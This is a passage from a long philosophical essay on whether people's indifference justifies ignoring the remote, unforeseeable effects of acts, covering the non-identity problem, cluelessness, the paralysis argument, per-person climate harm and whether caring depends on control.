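The philosopher Keekok Lee used such effects to argue for a stronger conclusion, that people should treat Mars with awe and humility, partly because its gravity helps to keep the Earth in an orbit where humans can live. Schwartz replied that the Earth needs only some planet of the right mass in the right place to play the "Mars role". This is a reason not to blow Mars up, but people could still reshape its surface as they liked, because the role doesn't depend on surface features such as canyons.

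### Whose indifference counts

"Nobody minds" can mean that nobody has an opinion or that nobody is worse off. Lead paint can poison a baby who has no opinion about it. Similarly, a wading bird cannot form a view about the Moon, but it may starve if weaker tides no longer uncover the mud where it feeds.

*Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (Routley and Routley, 1979) examines an argument for asking only humans whether they mind a change. According to this argument, value depends on the preferences of those who value things, their preferences depend on their interests, and those who value things are humans, so all value depends on human interests. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are doubtful. Someone who wants a forest to outlive them has a preference that does not serve their own interests. Some nonhumans may also value things, and some humans, such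 as newborn babies, do not yet value anything.

Routley and Routley also doubted that any human ability justifies the restriction. If being rational means proving theorems, many people aren't rational, and if it means solving practical problems, many animals are. They also asked why the qualification should be reasoning rather than the ability to mix concrete, which is a far more conspicuous feature of modern society.

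The indifference of living people is also weak evidence that future people will not mind. People today may not care that a store of toxic waste will leak in five hundred years, but the people it poisons will. Even if future people do not mind a change, something may still have been lost. Those who grow up beside a dead river may not miss the fish, because they have never seen any there.

Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule that counts an act as having a large impact if it has a large impact for any human. They expect people to agree about impact more often than about value. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not that it was good. The rule would protect a few people in the path of a diverted hurricane, even if everyone else was indifferent. But if one person minded every footprint on the Moon, any landing would count as having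 a large impact. The rule also leaves out animals unless some human cares about them.

### When the change alters who is born

Future people raise a further difficulty, because almost anything we do affects which of them will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split-second delay in conception would probably mean that a different sperm reached the egg.

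The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) introduces it by comparing three women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die at forty unless she takes a painless treatment that would let the child live to eighty. Refusing the treatment would clearly be wrong, because it would be much worse for her child. Sarah can have only children who will die at forty. Most people think she may have one, since the child's life is likely to be well worth living. Clare will have a child who dies at forty if she conceives now, but one who lives to eighty if she waits two months. Most people think she ought to wait.

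It is surprisingly hard to say why, as the following steps show.

1. If Clare waits, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm.
2. The child she conceives now could therefore never have lived to eighty. For that child, the alternative was not to exist.
3. A life of forty years that is well worth living is not worse for the child than never existing.
4. So conceiving now is worse for nobody.
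5. If an act cannot be wrong unless it is worse for somebody, Clare does nothing wrong.

Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong. This counts against saying that Clare harms her child or violates the child's rights. The difference is that Clare could have had another child who would have lived twice as long.

The same reasoning applies to whole societies. Suppose a country chooses a cheap energy policy that adds to global warming, and several centuries later the resulting floods and heatwaves kill many people. By changing how people lived, the policy also changed when they had children. None of the victims would have existed under a cleaner policy, so the cheap one was not worse for them. Some courts have faced a version of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most have rejected claims by children with genetic disorders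 who sued over medical negligence without which their parents would have had a different child.

David Boonin accepts the conclusion that such choices are not wrong, even though they make things go much worse. He compares them to not giving a small sum that would save a distant child's life, which most people regard as permissible. Parfit replied that it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would be worse for nobody and have no other moral flaw. He thought it makes no moral difference that the victims of the energy policy would not otherwise have existed. Others give the victims' suffering some weight, but less than if the policy had been worse for them. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024), Pummer tries to keep the idea that moral reasons come from individuals' points of view. Pummer holds that the suffering in a life is a reason not to create it,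 while the happiness in a life permits people to create it but does not require them to.

None of these views implies that people should be indifferent to who exists. If Parfit is right, nobody can excuse the energy policy by pointing out that its victims would not have existed without it. Parfit once proposed that, if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life. This proposal does not cover the choice between two populations that would be equally well off. Adding that neither is better would be natural, but it is a separate claim. Someone who thinks great achievements are good in themselves might prefer a population that includes a Mozart to an equally happy one that does not.

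People may also stop being indifferent about who is born once the child exists. Before a couple conceive, they usually have no reason to prefer one possible child to another who would be just as healthy and happy. Once they have a daughter, they would be horrified to exchange her for an equally happy stranger. These attitudes are consistent, because the couple now love a particular person.

Armstrong's claim that people are indifferent to which children are born is therefore most plausible for children whom nobody has met and whose lives would go equally well. Running a fan changes who will be alive in a hundred years, but as far as anyone can tell it does not make their lives worse. Burning more coal also changes who will be alive, but it leaves them a hotter and more dangerous world.

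## Effects whose victims cannot be foreseen

Switching on a fan today will change which children people conceive, and some of those children may cure diseases or start wars, so nobody can tell whether it will make the next century better or worse. This is awkward for consequentialists, who think the right act is the one with the best consequences, because nobody can foresee most of an act's consequences.

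James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argued that this leaves consequentialism unable to guide anyone. He imagined a bandit in Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and even now it doesn't settle whether he should have spared her, since nobody knows how history would have gone without her descendants.

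MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out the argument. Acts that change who exists have vast effects that nobody can trace. They include many of the most serious things people do, and a great many trivial acts lead to such changes later. The consequences that people can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which acts are right. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for this inability to tell whether the total consequences of one act are better than those of another.

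### Why the unknown effects do not fade

Hilary Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) why the effects of an act do not die away. Suppose a man walking home stops to help an old woman across the road. This delays or hurries the people they pass afterwards, so before long some couple conceives a different child from the one they would have had. Everything that child does is a consequence of the man's kindness, and the number of such children grows with each generation. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had compared the effects of an act to ripples dying away on a pond, and G. E. Moore had tentatively suggested something similar in 1903.

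The good and bad effects are also unlikely to balance. Some will cancel out, but Greaves points out that a long series of random steps rarely ends near where it began. Suppose an act has 10,000 unknown effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. On average, their sum will be about 80 above or below zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. If helping the old woman is worth 1, the unknown effects will almost certainly outweigh it. Lenman was therefore right about actual consequences. The chance that helping her turns out for the best, over the whole of history, is barely above 50%.

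### How they cancel in expectation

People can still choose by expected value, which depends only on what they know. Take one possible distant effect, a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century whose rule would be worth −D. Perhaps the dictator will exist if the man helps the old woman and not otherwise, or perhaps it is the other way round. If the man has no more reason to believe one story than the other, he should give both the same probability, q. The dictator then contributes

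q × (−D) + q × (+D) = 0

to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. The same is true of every other effect that could as easily follow from either act. What remains is the old woman's safe crossing, which is a good reason to help her.

Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when their evidence doesn't favour any of them. The rule is notorious for giving contradictory answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The chance that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours.

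Greaves accepts that the rule fails when people apply it without restriction, but thinks that some narrower version must be true. People rely on such a version when they expect an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time, and medical researchers do too when they begin a trial without favouring any result. In the old woman's case, it is also clear how to divide up the possibilities, because every story in which helping her leads to the dictator has an exact counterpart in which walking on does. I find this convincing, because someone who gave the first story a probability of 90% could give no reason for that number.

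Lenman's other objection is harder to dismiss. He imagined someone planning the D-Day landings who has no idea which of two plans will kill more people, but knows that under one a dog will break its leg. The dog's injury is a reason to choose the other plan, but a ridiculously small one compared with the lives at stake. If the unknown effects of our actions cancel, all our everyday moral reasons are similarly small compared with what is at stake.

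An online essay that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, answers that high stakes nobody can foresee do not change ordinary judgments of expected value. This seems right about the planner, who has one reason to spare the dog and none against. The injury to the dog's leg is minor compared with the war, but the war does not make it less painful.

The essay also argues that something can matter even if nobody can keep track of it, so consequentialism might be true even if it gave no guidance. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, likewise argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a world independent of their minds. But Lenman was asking for guidance, and only the expected-value reply provides any.

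### When the evidence points both ways

That reply covers what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, where an unknown effect could follow from either act in exactly the same way. Greaves thinks it fails for complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect that one act's remote effects will be better, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no agreed way to weigh these reasons against each other.

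Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because those children may have children of their own and parents may have fewer when more survive. These effects could easily be larger than the benefit to the children saved, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. We cannot treat these arguments as symmetrical, as we can the two stories about the dictator.

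Some invented numbers show the consequence. Suppose a net gives a child 60 more years of life, and that the effects through population will be worth either 200 years of life or −200. Somebody who thinks there is a 55% chance that they will be good gets an expected value of

60 + 0.55 × 200 − 0.45 × 200 = 80.

Someone who puts the chance at 30% gets −20. If the evidence doesn't favour either figure, a reasonable person may have to keep both in mind, along with every figure in between. Philosophers call this having imprecise credences.

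Greaves compares three rules for choosing in this state.

- A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Here it permits both giving and not giving.
- A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on even one set. Here it forbids both.
- On a third rule, there is no definite fact about whether either act is permissible.

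Greaves tentatively prefers the third, because it best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If both acts were simply permitted, a donor could toss a coin and think no more about it. But Greaves points out that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage to choose, so the discomfort may have some other source.

Later writers have mostly made the problem look worse. In 2021 Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* that the liberal rule, combined with honest uncertainty about remote effects, undermines many charity rankings that effective altruists accept. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's division between simple and complex cases fails, so even the simple cases are a problem.

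The distinction between simple and complex cluelessness works better for effects than for whole acts. A trip to the supermarket disturbs the air in ways that could as easily do good as harm, but it also burns petrol and supports one shop over another, and those effects tend in a particular direction. The chaotic part of an act's influence on the weather is about as clear a case of simple cluelessness as there is, even if the act's other effects leave us with complex cluelessness.

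### The storm that comes six days late

Armstrong replied to Slepnev that people would hardly mind if the same weather came six days late. That reply can be tested on a case where the date of a storm decides who dies. Two fishing boats, the *Alma* and the *Bess*, each have a crew of five and go to sea in alternate weeks. A storm will drown the crew of the *Alma* if it comes on Thursday, or the crew of the *Bess* if it comes six days later, on Wednesday. Somebody on shore is about to switch on a fan, which will move the storm from one date to the other.

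In one version of the story, the fan's owner does not know which storm date goes with which switch position. In the other, a perfect forecaster has told the owner that the storm will come on Thursday if the fan stays off and on Wednesday if it runs.

| What the owner knows | Fan | Risk to each of the *Alma*'s crew | Risk to each of the *Bess*'s crew | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Off | 50% | 50% | 5 |
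| No forecast | On | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Perfect forecast | Off | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Perfect forecast | On | 0% | 100% | 5 |

Someone who counts only totals has no preference in either version, as long as the ten sailors all have the same amount to lose. Armstrong's reply succeeds completely for such a person, because the delay changes which five people die without making the outcome better or worse.

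Many people think instead that each victim has a separate complaint, which someone else's good luck cannot cancel. If the owner hears the forecast and runs the fan anyway, the crew of the *Bess* go from complete safety to certain death for the sake of a cool kitchen, and the survival of the *Alma*'s crew does not answer their complaint. On this view, Armstrong's reply fails once the owner knows the forecast, even though the overall pattern of storms is the same.

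Without the forecast, it matters whether we judge complaints by the risks beforehand or by what happened. The fan leaves every sailor's risk at 50%, so nobody has grounds to object beforehand. But suppose the owner runs the fan and the *Bess* sinks. The crew would have lived if the owner had left the fan off and put up with the heat. If the fan had stayed off and the *Alma* had sunk, the *Alma*'s crew would have died, but the owner would only have failed to save them. Someone who judges by outcomes and thinks that killing is worse than letting die therefore has a reason to leave the fan off, and the same reasoning applies to nearly everything else people do.

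### The paralysis argument

*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) turned this into a general challenge to non-consequentialists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

1. Almost any outing, such as a drive to the supermarket, may change who is born, and through them a growing share of later history.
2. Over the centuries, the outing will therefore cause many deaths that would not otherwise have happened. It will also prevent about as many.
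3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm, and stronger than the reasons for giving equal benefits.
4. So the deaths that the outing prevents do not make up for the deaths that it causes.
5. Someone who stays at home and sits still merely allows whatever happens.
6. The remote deaths matter far more than anything the outing could foreseeably achieve, such as buying milk.
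7. So people should do as little as possible.

The arithmetic is simple. Count each death prevented as +1 and each death caused as −w, where w is greater than 1 because causing harm is worse than failing to help. If an outing causes N deaths, prevents N others and has a foreseeable benefit b, its value is

N − wN + b = b − (w − 1)N.

If w = 2 and N = 100, the outing breaks even only if it does as much foreseeable good as saving 100 lives. For someone who counts totals, w = 1, so the remote deaths drop out of the calculation and the outing to fetch milk is worthwhile.

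MacAskill and Mogensen use road accidents to show that N could be large. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal crash. An act that changes the identities of a few hundred future motorists will probably lead to a few fatal crashes and prevent a few others.

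Ordinary life has been compared to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A high roll kills a stranger, a low roll saves one, and the player earns a dollar either way. Most people who believe in a special duty not to kill would refuse to play, even if both outcomes were equally likely.

Howard Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had reached a similar conclusion by considering the weather. Even a hermit who only tends a garden will, over the years, set off some storms that kill people and prevent others that would have killed just as many. If preventing some deaths cannot justify causing others, the hermit ought to waste away or commit suicide. MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos is a distraction, since births alone are enough for the argument. They also think chaotic systems often keep their overall pattern when disturbed.

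All three philosophers in this debate think it absurd to conclude that one should sit still until one starves, and they ask which premise to give up. Nye gives up the third and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. But that premise also explains why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save five others, so giving it up is justified only if the other premises are secure.

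### Attempts to escape

Some critics attack the fifth premise. They argue that staying still can do harm, as when an earthquake throws you onto somebody who will suffocate unless you move. And if your sitting still determines a whole future history, perhaps you bring that history about just as much as a motorist would. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not certain about this, but reply that even if a whole history depends on your sitting still, each event in it might have happened anyway under most of your other options. They also think that any way of life designed to minimise harm done would be nearly as dreadful as sitting still.

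Other critics say that other people are responsible for remote deaths. If you delay a couple by driving to the shops, and their child grows up to commit murder, they blame the murderer. But MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator, knowing that a competitor will sell them otherwise. The dealer ought to refuse, although the dictator would do the killing. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a response posted on an online forum, objects to the notion of cause itself. In the broadest sense, every event causes practically everything that comes after it within its reach, so it means very little to say that a drive caused a distant death. This is a fair reason to doubt that the motorist is a killer, but it doesn't settle which narrower sense of "cause" ought to matter.

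Lenman suggested that people should ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a button that has a tiny chance of killing one person. Suppose that chance is just low enough to ignore. If the button had the same chance of killing a million people, nobody should press it without thinking again. So no fixed probability could separate the risks that matter from those that don't.

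This is a good argument against a fixed level, but people don't need a fixed level to disregard the remote effects of a shopping trip. Pressing the button makes deaths more likely than leaving it alone does. As far as anybody can tell, driving to the supermarket doesn't make any remote death more likely than staying at home does, so those deaths are not foreseeable effects of the trip in the sense used throughout this inquiry.

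Charlotte Unruh uses this difference to defend the third premise in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020). She argues that the special reason against doing harm does not apply to an act that leaves everybody's risk of harm unchanged. On this view, the owner of the fan may run it if there is no forecast, because each sailor faces a 50% risk either way, but may not run it if there is one. Unruh defends the same position in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), a reply to MacAskill and Mogensen.

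MacAskill and Mogensen had anticipated this reply and offered a counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. Everybody in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance lowers everybody's risk of death. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

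*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a similar case by the philosopher Kowalczyk. People are shut inside suitcases, and nobody knows who is in the one on top of a bridge. Pushing it off would kill the person inside but lower everyone's risk of death from two thirds to one third. If equal or lower risk for everybody is enough to justify killing, it seems one should push.

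Both examples lower the total risk by exchanging one kind of danger for another. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over and killed but less likely to die for lack of treatment. Unruh argues against such exchanges elsewhere in the same work. A factory owner who puts more waste into a river may make up for it by filtering the same amount out of that river, but not by cleaning the air, even if the neighbours' overall risk is the same. The fan makes no such exchange, because each sailor's chance of drowning and each person's chance of dying in a heatwave or a car crash are the same whether it is on or off. One can therefore object to the ambulance without objecting to the fan.

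A defender of the paralysis argument could answer that one risk does rise, the risk of dying because of something the fan's owner did, which is zero if the owner sits still. The disagreement is then about whether to count this risk separately. It is hard to see what a sailor would gain from that, since the chance of drowning stays at 50% and only the explanation changes. Unruh's defence is therefore the most promising reply, but it works only for those who judge complaints by the risks people face beforehand.

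MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. The remote deaths outweigh the milk because the milk is a small, short-term benefit. If people instead devote their lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely, the expected benefits are also enormous and may justify going out. They admit that living this way is extraordinarily demanding, since it permits little else. It also requires confidence about which acts will improve the distant future, and Greaves's complex cases are a reason to doubt that people have it.

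### Small shares of a known harm

A fan's effects are large and have no known direction. Other acts have effects in a known direction that are too small for anyone to notice. Derek Parfit devised the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times a day, and every turn worsens the victim's pain by an amount too slight to feel, but by the end of the day the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

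The torturers cannot have become innocent by reorganising their work. If severe pain amounts to 1,000 small units, each torturer used to add 1,000 units to one victim and now adds one unit to each of 1,000 victims, so each causes as much pain as before. Parfit thought an act could be wrong because of effects nobody can perceive, or because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

Philosophers have argued over whether one person's greenhouse gases are like this. In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday. He wanted governments to deal with climate change, but he denied that the drive itself harms anyone, because the climate will warm with or without it and nobody could trace a particular flood or heatwave to it. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is going to flood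 anyway.

John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in *Against Denialism* (2019) that the atmosphere is too unstable for this comparison. A quart of water barely changes the flood, but the exhaust from a car disturbs the air, and the disturbance grows until it changes which storms occur and where they strike. The drive therefore does make a difference, because some people will die who would have lived if the driver had stayed at home.

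If Broome had stopped there, he would have shown only that a Sunday drive is like a fan. The storms it causes are matched, as far as anyone can tell, by the storms it prevents. But the drive also adds carbon dioxide to the air, which traps heat and makes harmful weather more likely on balance. Broome concluded that one person's emissions may do harm and certainly do *expected* harm. The drive has two kinds of effect on the weather, and only one survives in the calculation:

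expected harm = 0 (from chaos) + tonnes emitted × expected harm per tonne (from warming).

Several people have tried to estimate the second term. John Nolt, an American philosopher, estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions seriously harm or kill one or two people. He multiplied the total harm he expected over the next thousand years by one American's share of the emissions. Broome, in *Climate Matters* (2012), estimated that a typical lifetime's emissions in a rich country destroy about six months of healthy life. The economist Daniel Bressler calculated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, about the lifetime emissions of three and a half Americans, would cause one extra death by 2100.

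These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Nolt included serious harms short of death and looked ahead a thousand years, while Bressler counted only deaths from changes in temperature. Bressler also assumed about 4°C of warming by 2100, and the figure would be lower with less warming. But both figures put the expected harm above zero. By Bressler's figure, a Sunday drive that emits 20 kg of carbon dioxide causes about one 220,000th of a death. That is a small risk to impose for an afternoon's pleasure, but many people would hesitate to press a button with a one in 220,000 chance of killing a stranger.

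Ewan Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong denied in 2018 that such a drive has any expected harm. One reason to doubt that it does is that harm might come in steps, so that a few kilograms of gas will usually change nothing, but there would still be expected harm. Suppose, to keep Bressler's average, that nothing happens until the world has emitted another million tonnes, and then about 225 people die. If nobody knows how close the next step is, a drive that emits 20 kg has a one in 50 million chance of setting it off, so the expected harm is again about one 220,000th of a death. The driver would need some evidence that the next step is a long way off to avoid this result.

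A driver who cleans up afterwards can undo one kind of effect but not the other. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, compares climate change to cases in which people have already set a harm in motion and can still stop it. Suppose the driver pays for a machine that removes 20 kg of carbon dioxide from the air right after the drive. Carbon dioxide mixes worldwide, so this cancels the added warming for everybody. It does not bring back the weather there would have been without the drive. Different storms will still kill different people, and the machine will disturb the air as well. Yet hardly anyone would think the driver had left something undone, because the objection to the drive was that it made the world slightly more dangerous, and removing the carbon dioxide cancels that added danger.

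### Poison without known victims

If people may disregard the effects of a fan because they cannot foresee whom it will kill, it may seem that they could also release poison into a river as long as they did not know who would drink from it. This would be a terrible rule, because it would allow a factory owner to poison a city of strangers but not a well used by a single neighbour.

In an example from Nye, a dictator is about to shoot five innocent people. You can stop him by shooting one other innocent person yourself, or by pressing a button that makes a computer pick four people at random from everyone in the world and sends robots to kill them. Not knowing who the four will be would be a grotesque reason to press the button.

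Not knowing whom an act will harm is different from not knowing whether it will raise or lower the risk of harm. Suppose that a poison will kill 10 of the 100,000 people who drink from a reservoir, and nobody can tell which 10. Releasing it adds one in 10,000 to each person's risk of death, so all 100,000 have a complaint before anybody falls ill. If the fan's owner has no forecast, each sailor's risk is the same whether or not the fan runs. Even an owner who later learned who died in the storm would have had no reason beforehand to leave the fan off.

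So a rule against foreseeable harm forbids the poison if "foreseeable" means that the act makes the harm more likely, even when nobody could name the victim or describe how the harm will come about. Burning coal breaks the rule for the same reason.

Unruh doubts that foreseeability can separate the cases so easily. It is clearly wrong to spill a chemical into a well knowing that it will eventually turn poisonous, but not when or with what effects. Unruh argues that the remote deaths in the paralysis argument are foreseeable in the same way, because people can know that their acts will lead to some deaths even if they cannot say whose.

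That is true, but people know that spilling the chemical will make the well water more dangerous. They know only that a shopping trip will cause some people to die and others to live. Unruh's own condition about risk marks this difference without appealing to how remote or complicated the harm is.

Real cases can be harder to classify. Someone who knows nothing about a chemical still has evidence that spilling it into drinking water would do harm, because far more substances make water worse than make it better. They might claim not to know the direction of its effect, since it could be a medicine, but they could read the label or have the chemical tested. No label or test available today would show a fan's owner which way the fan will send next month's storms.

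## Whether caring depends on control

Someone who cannot predict how a fan will affect hurricanes gains nothing by thinking about them before switching it on. People may ignore hurricanes here because they do not mind which storms come, as Armstrong believed, or only because they cannot control them, as Slepnev replied. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how caring depends on control, and people often confuse three claims about that.

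- People value only what they can influence.
- People attend to and deliberate about only what they can influence.
- People have obligations only where they have control.

Only the claim about value would let anyone infer indifference from neglect, and it is the least plausible of the three.

### Wanting what nobody can bring about

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished wishing from choosing. A person can wish for something impossible, such as immortality, or for something they can't bring about, such as a particular athlete winning a competition. But people choose only what they think they could achieve by their own efforts. A spectator can therefore care who wins without being able to affect the result.

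Some philosophers would say that the spectator has no real desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango, for example, is ready to go to the fridge or the shop for one. It is hard to explain desires that no action could satisfy on this theory, such as the desire never to have been born. Its defenders can answer that these are mere wishes, or that the person would act if they believed that acting would help.

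In 1994, the British philosopher Galen Strawson argued against the theory that wanting is a disposition to act. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that grow fixed to the ground of their planet. They think, feel and take a deep interest in the local weather, but they cannot act at all. Still, it seems natural to say that they want the sun to come out. Roughley agrees in *Wanting and Affect* that the story refutes the theory.

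Grief is a more familiar example. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, notes that bereaved people want the dead person back and know that nothing can be done. Milligan calls such desires helpless and distinguishes them from whimsical ones, such as wanting the sun to shine on some date in the remote future. The person can't control the sunshine either, but this desire is whimsical because the person sees no value in it and does not need it for a good life. Concern for someone else can make even an odd desire serious. In Milligan's example, a man wants a strange substance on a distant planet to be water because his best friend has written a paper arguing that it is.

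People cannot control whether a hurricane hits a city, but wanting it to miss is not a whim. They have equally little control over the shape of next month's clouds, and a desire about that usually would be a whim. Control therefore cannot explain why people care about the hurricane and not the clouds.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, adds that people can want something without caring about it. Someone may feel like flicking a crumb off the table but would not mind if the desire disappeared. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and feels they have lapsed if their interest fades.

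Frankfurt also describes how something can be important to people who have never thought about it. The ancient Greeks had no idea that vitamins existed, but vitamins were important to them because they cared about their health. In the same way, a draught that will grow into a hurricane is important to the people in its path because they care about their homes, even though they give the draught no thought.

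Frankfurt holds that nothing is important to a person unless it makes a difference that the person cares about. *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) challenges the related principle that whatever a person cares about is important to them, arguing that caring can blind people to what is really important. Neither Frankfurt's view nor this objection makes importance depend on control.

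### What people deliberate about

The claim about deliberation is much closer to the truth. Aristotle wrote that nobody deliberates about the solstices, about droughts and rains, or about finding treasure, and that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. People start from an aim and work backwards to something they can do, perhaps with help from friends. If they find that a necessary step is impossible, such as getting money they need, they give up.

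People can still want something after they stop looking for a way to get it. A farmer who knows no way to make it rain still wants rain. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius recorded a prayer in which the Athenians asked Zeus to send rain on their fields. The prayer is imperfect evidence, because people who pray may believe they have some influence, but the Athenians plainly wanted rain long before cloud seeding existed.

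People can deliberate only about effects they can foresee, so a fan's owner cannot deliberate about its influence on next month's rain. But the effects need not be certain. Aristotle thought that people deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because they have more doubts about how to navigate.

People attend to more things than they deliberate about. They follow elections in countries where they cannot vote and watch storms on the far side of an ocean. They also deliberate about how to live with things they cannot prevent, as when a city builds a reservoir in case of drought. So caring depends on control only in the sense that people have reason to deliberate about an outcome to the extent that they think they can change its probability or its effect on them.

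### Fitting desires to powers

Some philosophers have thought that people would be happier if they valued only what they controlled. In *The Handbook*, the Stoic Epictetus taught that we control our opinions and desires, but not our health, property or reputation. He advised his readers to stop being averse to illness and death, and to wish for things to happen as they do. He suggested they start by reminding themselves that a jug is only a jug, so that they would not be upset when it broke. They should then remember, when kissing a wife or child, that they were kissing a mortal.

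In *Discourse on the Method of Rightly Conducting the Reason*, Descartes (1637) resolved to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He noticed that people do not regret not owning the kingdoms of China or Mexico. He thought that if sick people came to see health as equally out of reach, they would stop longing for it too.

Epictetus and Descartes advised people not to care about what they cannot control. Nobody would need this advice if people stopped caring about things as soon as they lost control of them. Epictetus prescribed constant practice, and Descartes admitted that following his maxim took long discipline and repeated meditation. Their books are therefore evidence against the claim that ordinary people value only what they can influence.

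Descartes's other remark, that nobody pines for wings, is better evidence for the claim, but people who never regret their lack of wings might still gladly accept a pair. The Stoics called health "indifferent" because they thought a good life did not require it, yet they considered it reasonable to choose health over illness when one could. By the definition used here, a person who would make that choice is not indifferent.

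It is also unclear how far people can change what they care about. Frankfurt thinks nobody can start or stop loving someone merely by deciding to. Helm argues in *Freedom of the Heart* that people have a kind of freedom to change what they care about, and that emotions are central to determining what they value.

Even if people could fit their values to their powers, we would have reason not to trust the result. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) considers the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose the fox used to value the grapes at 10 and some nearby berries at 4, so that a fence around the vine left him 6 worse off. Once he stops wanting the grapes, a planner who asks him about the fence will record a loss of 0. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them, so his new preference can hardly justify the fence. Elster called this adaptive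 preference formation and presented it as a problem for utilitarians who judge societies by how well they satisfy people's wants.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen used a real example from 1944, a year after the great famine in Bengal. Researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health, and 48.5% of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows described it as poor or indifferent. Sen thought the widows had probably got used to expecting little, not that they were so much healthier.

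Adapting is not always a mistake. Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Epictetus advised. The fox may also be wrong about the grapes, which could be sweet. In one of Elster's epigraphs, the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggests that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. Ben Colburn argued in 2011 that adaptive preferences undermine a person's autonomy because they come from influences the person cannot be aware of. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that whether one is rational depends on how the person appraises it. For example, a footballer who loses a leg and takes up chess may be glad to have come to love it.

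People's indifference to the details of the weather could be a case of sour grapes, in which they stop wanting what they cannot have. If so, it would be a mistake to build that indifference into a storm-steering machine as a settled value, because people might want something different once they had the choice. But hurricanes do not fit this explanation, because people who live in the path of one care where it goes even though they cannot control it.

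### Desires about strangers

Another reason to give some desires less weight is that they have little to do with the life of the person who has them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Years later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers, and Parfit never hears of it.

According to the simplest desire theory, this makes Parfit's own life go better. He found that implausible and suggested counting only desires about one's own life.

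Later philosophers proposed other restrictions. In 1980 Mark Overvold counted only desires for states of affairs that require the person to exist. He wanted to allow for self-sacrifice, because the simple theory seems to imply that a soldier who dies to save his friends has done well for himself if this is what he most wants. In 2006 Chris Heathwood proposed that getting what you want benefits you only if you believe that you are getting it.

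None of these restrictions is about control. A bride's desire for sunshine on her wedding day counts for all three philosophers, although she cannot affect the weather, because it is about her own life and she will notice whether it comes true. If a man pays for a stranger's operation and never learns that it worked, his desire for the stranger's recovery counts for none of them, even though he brought the recovery about.

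The restrictions also concern only what is good for the person who has the desire. The stranger's recovery is still good for the stranger, and Parfit did want it. Similarly, the owner of a fan may gain nothing if a distant city escapes a hurricane, but can still prefer that it escape.

### Three neighbours and a storm

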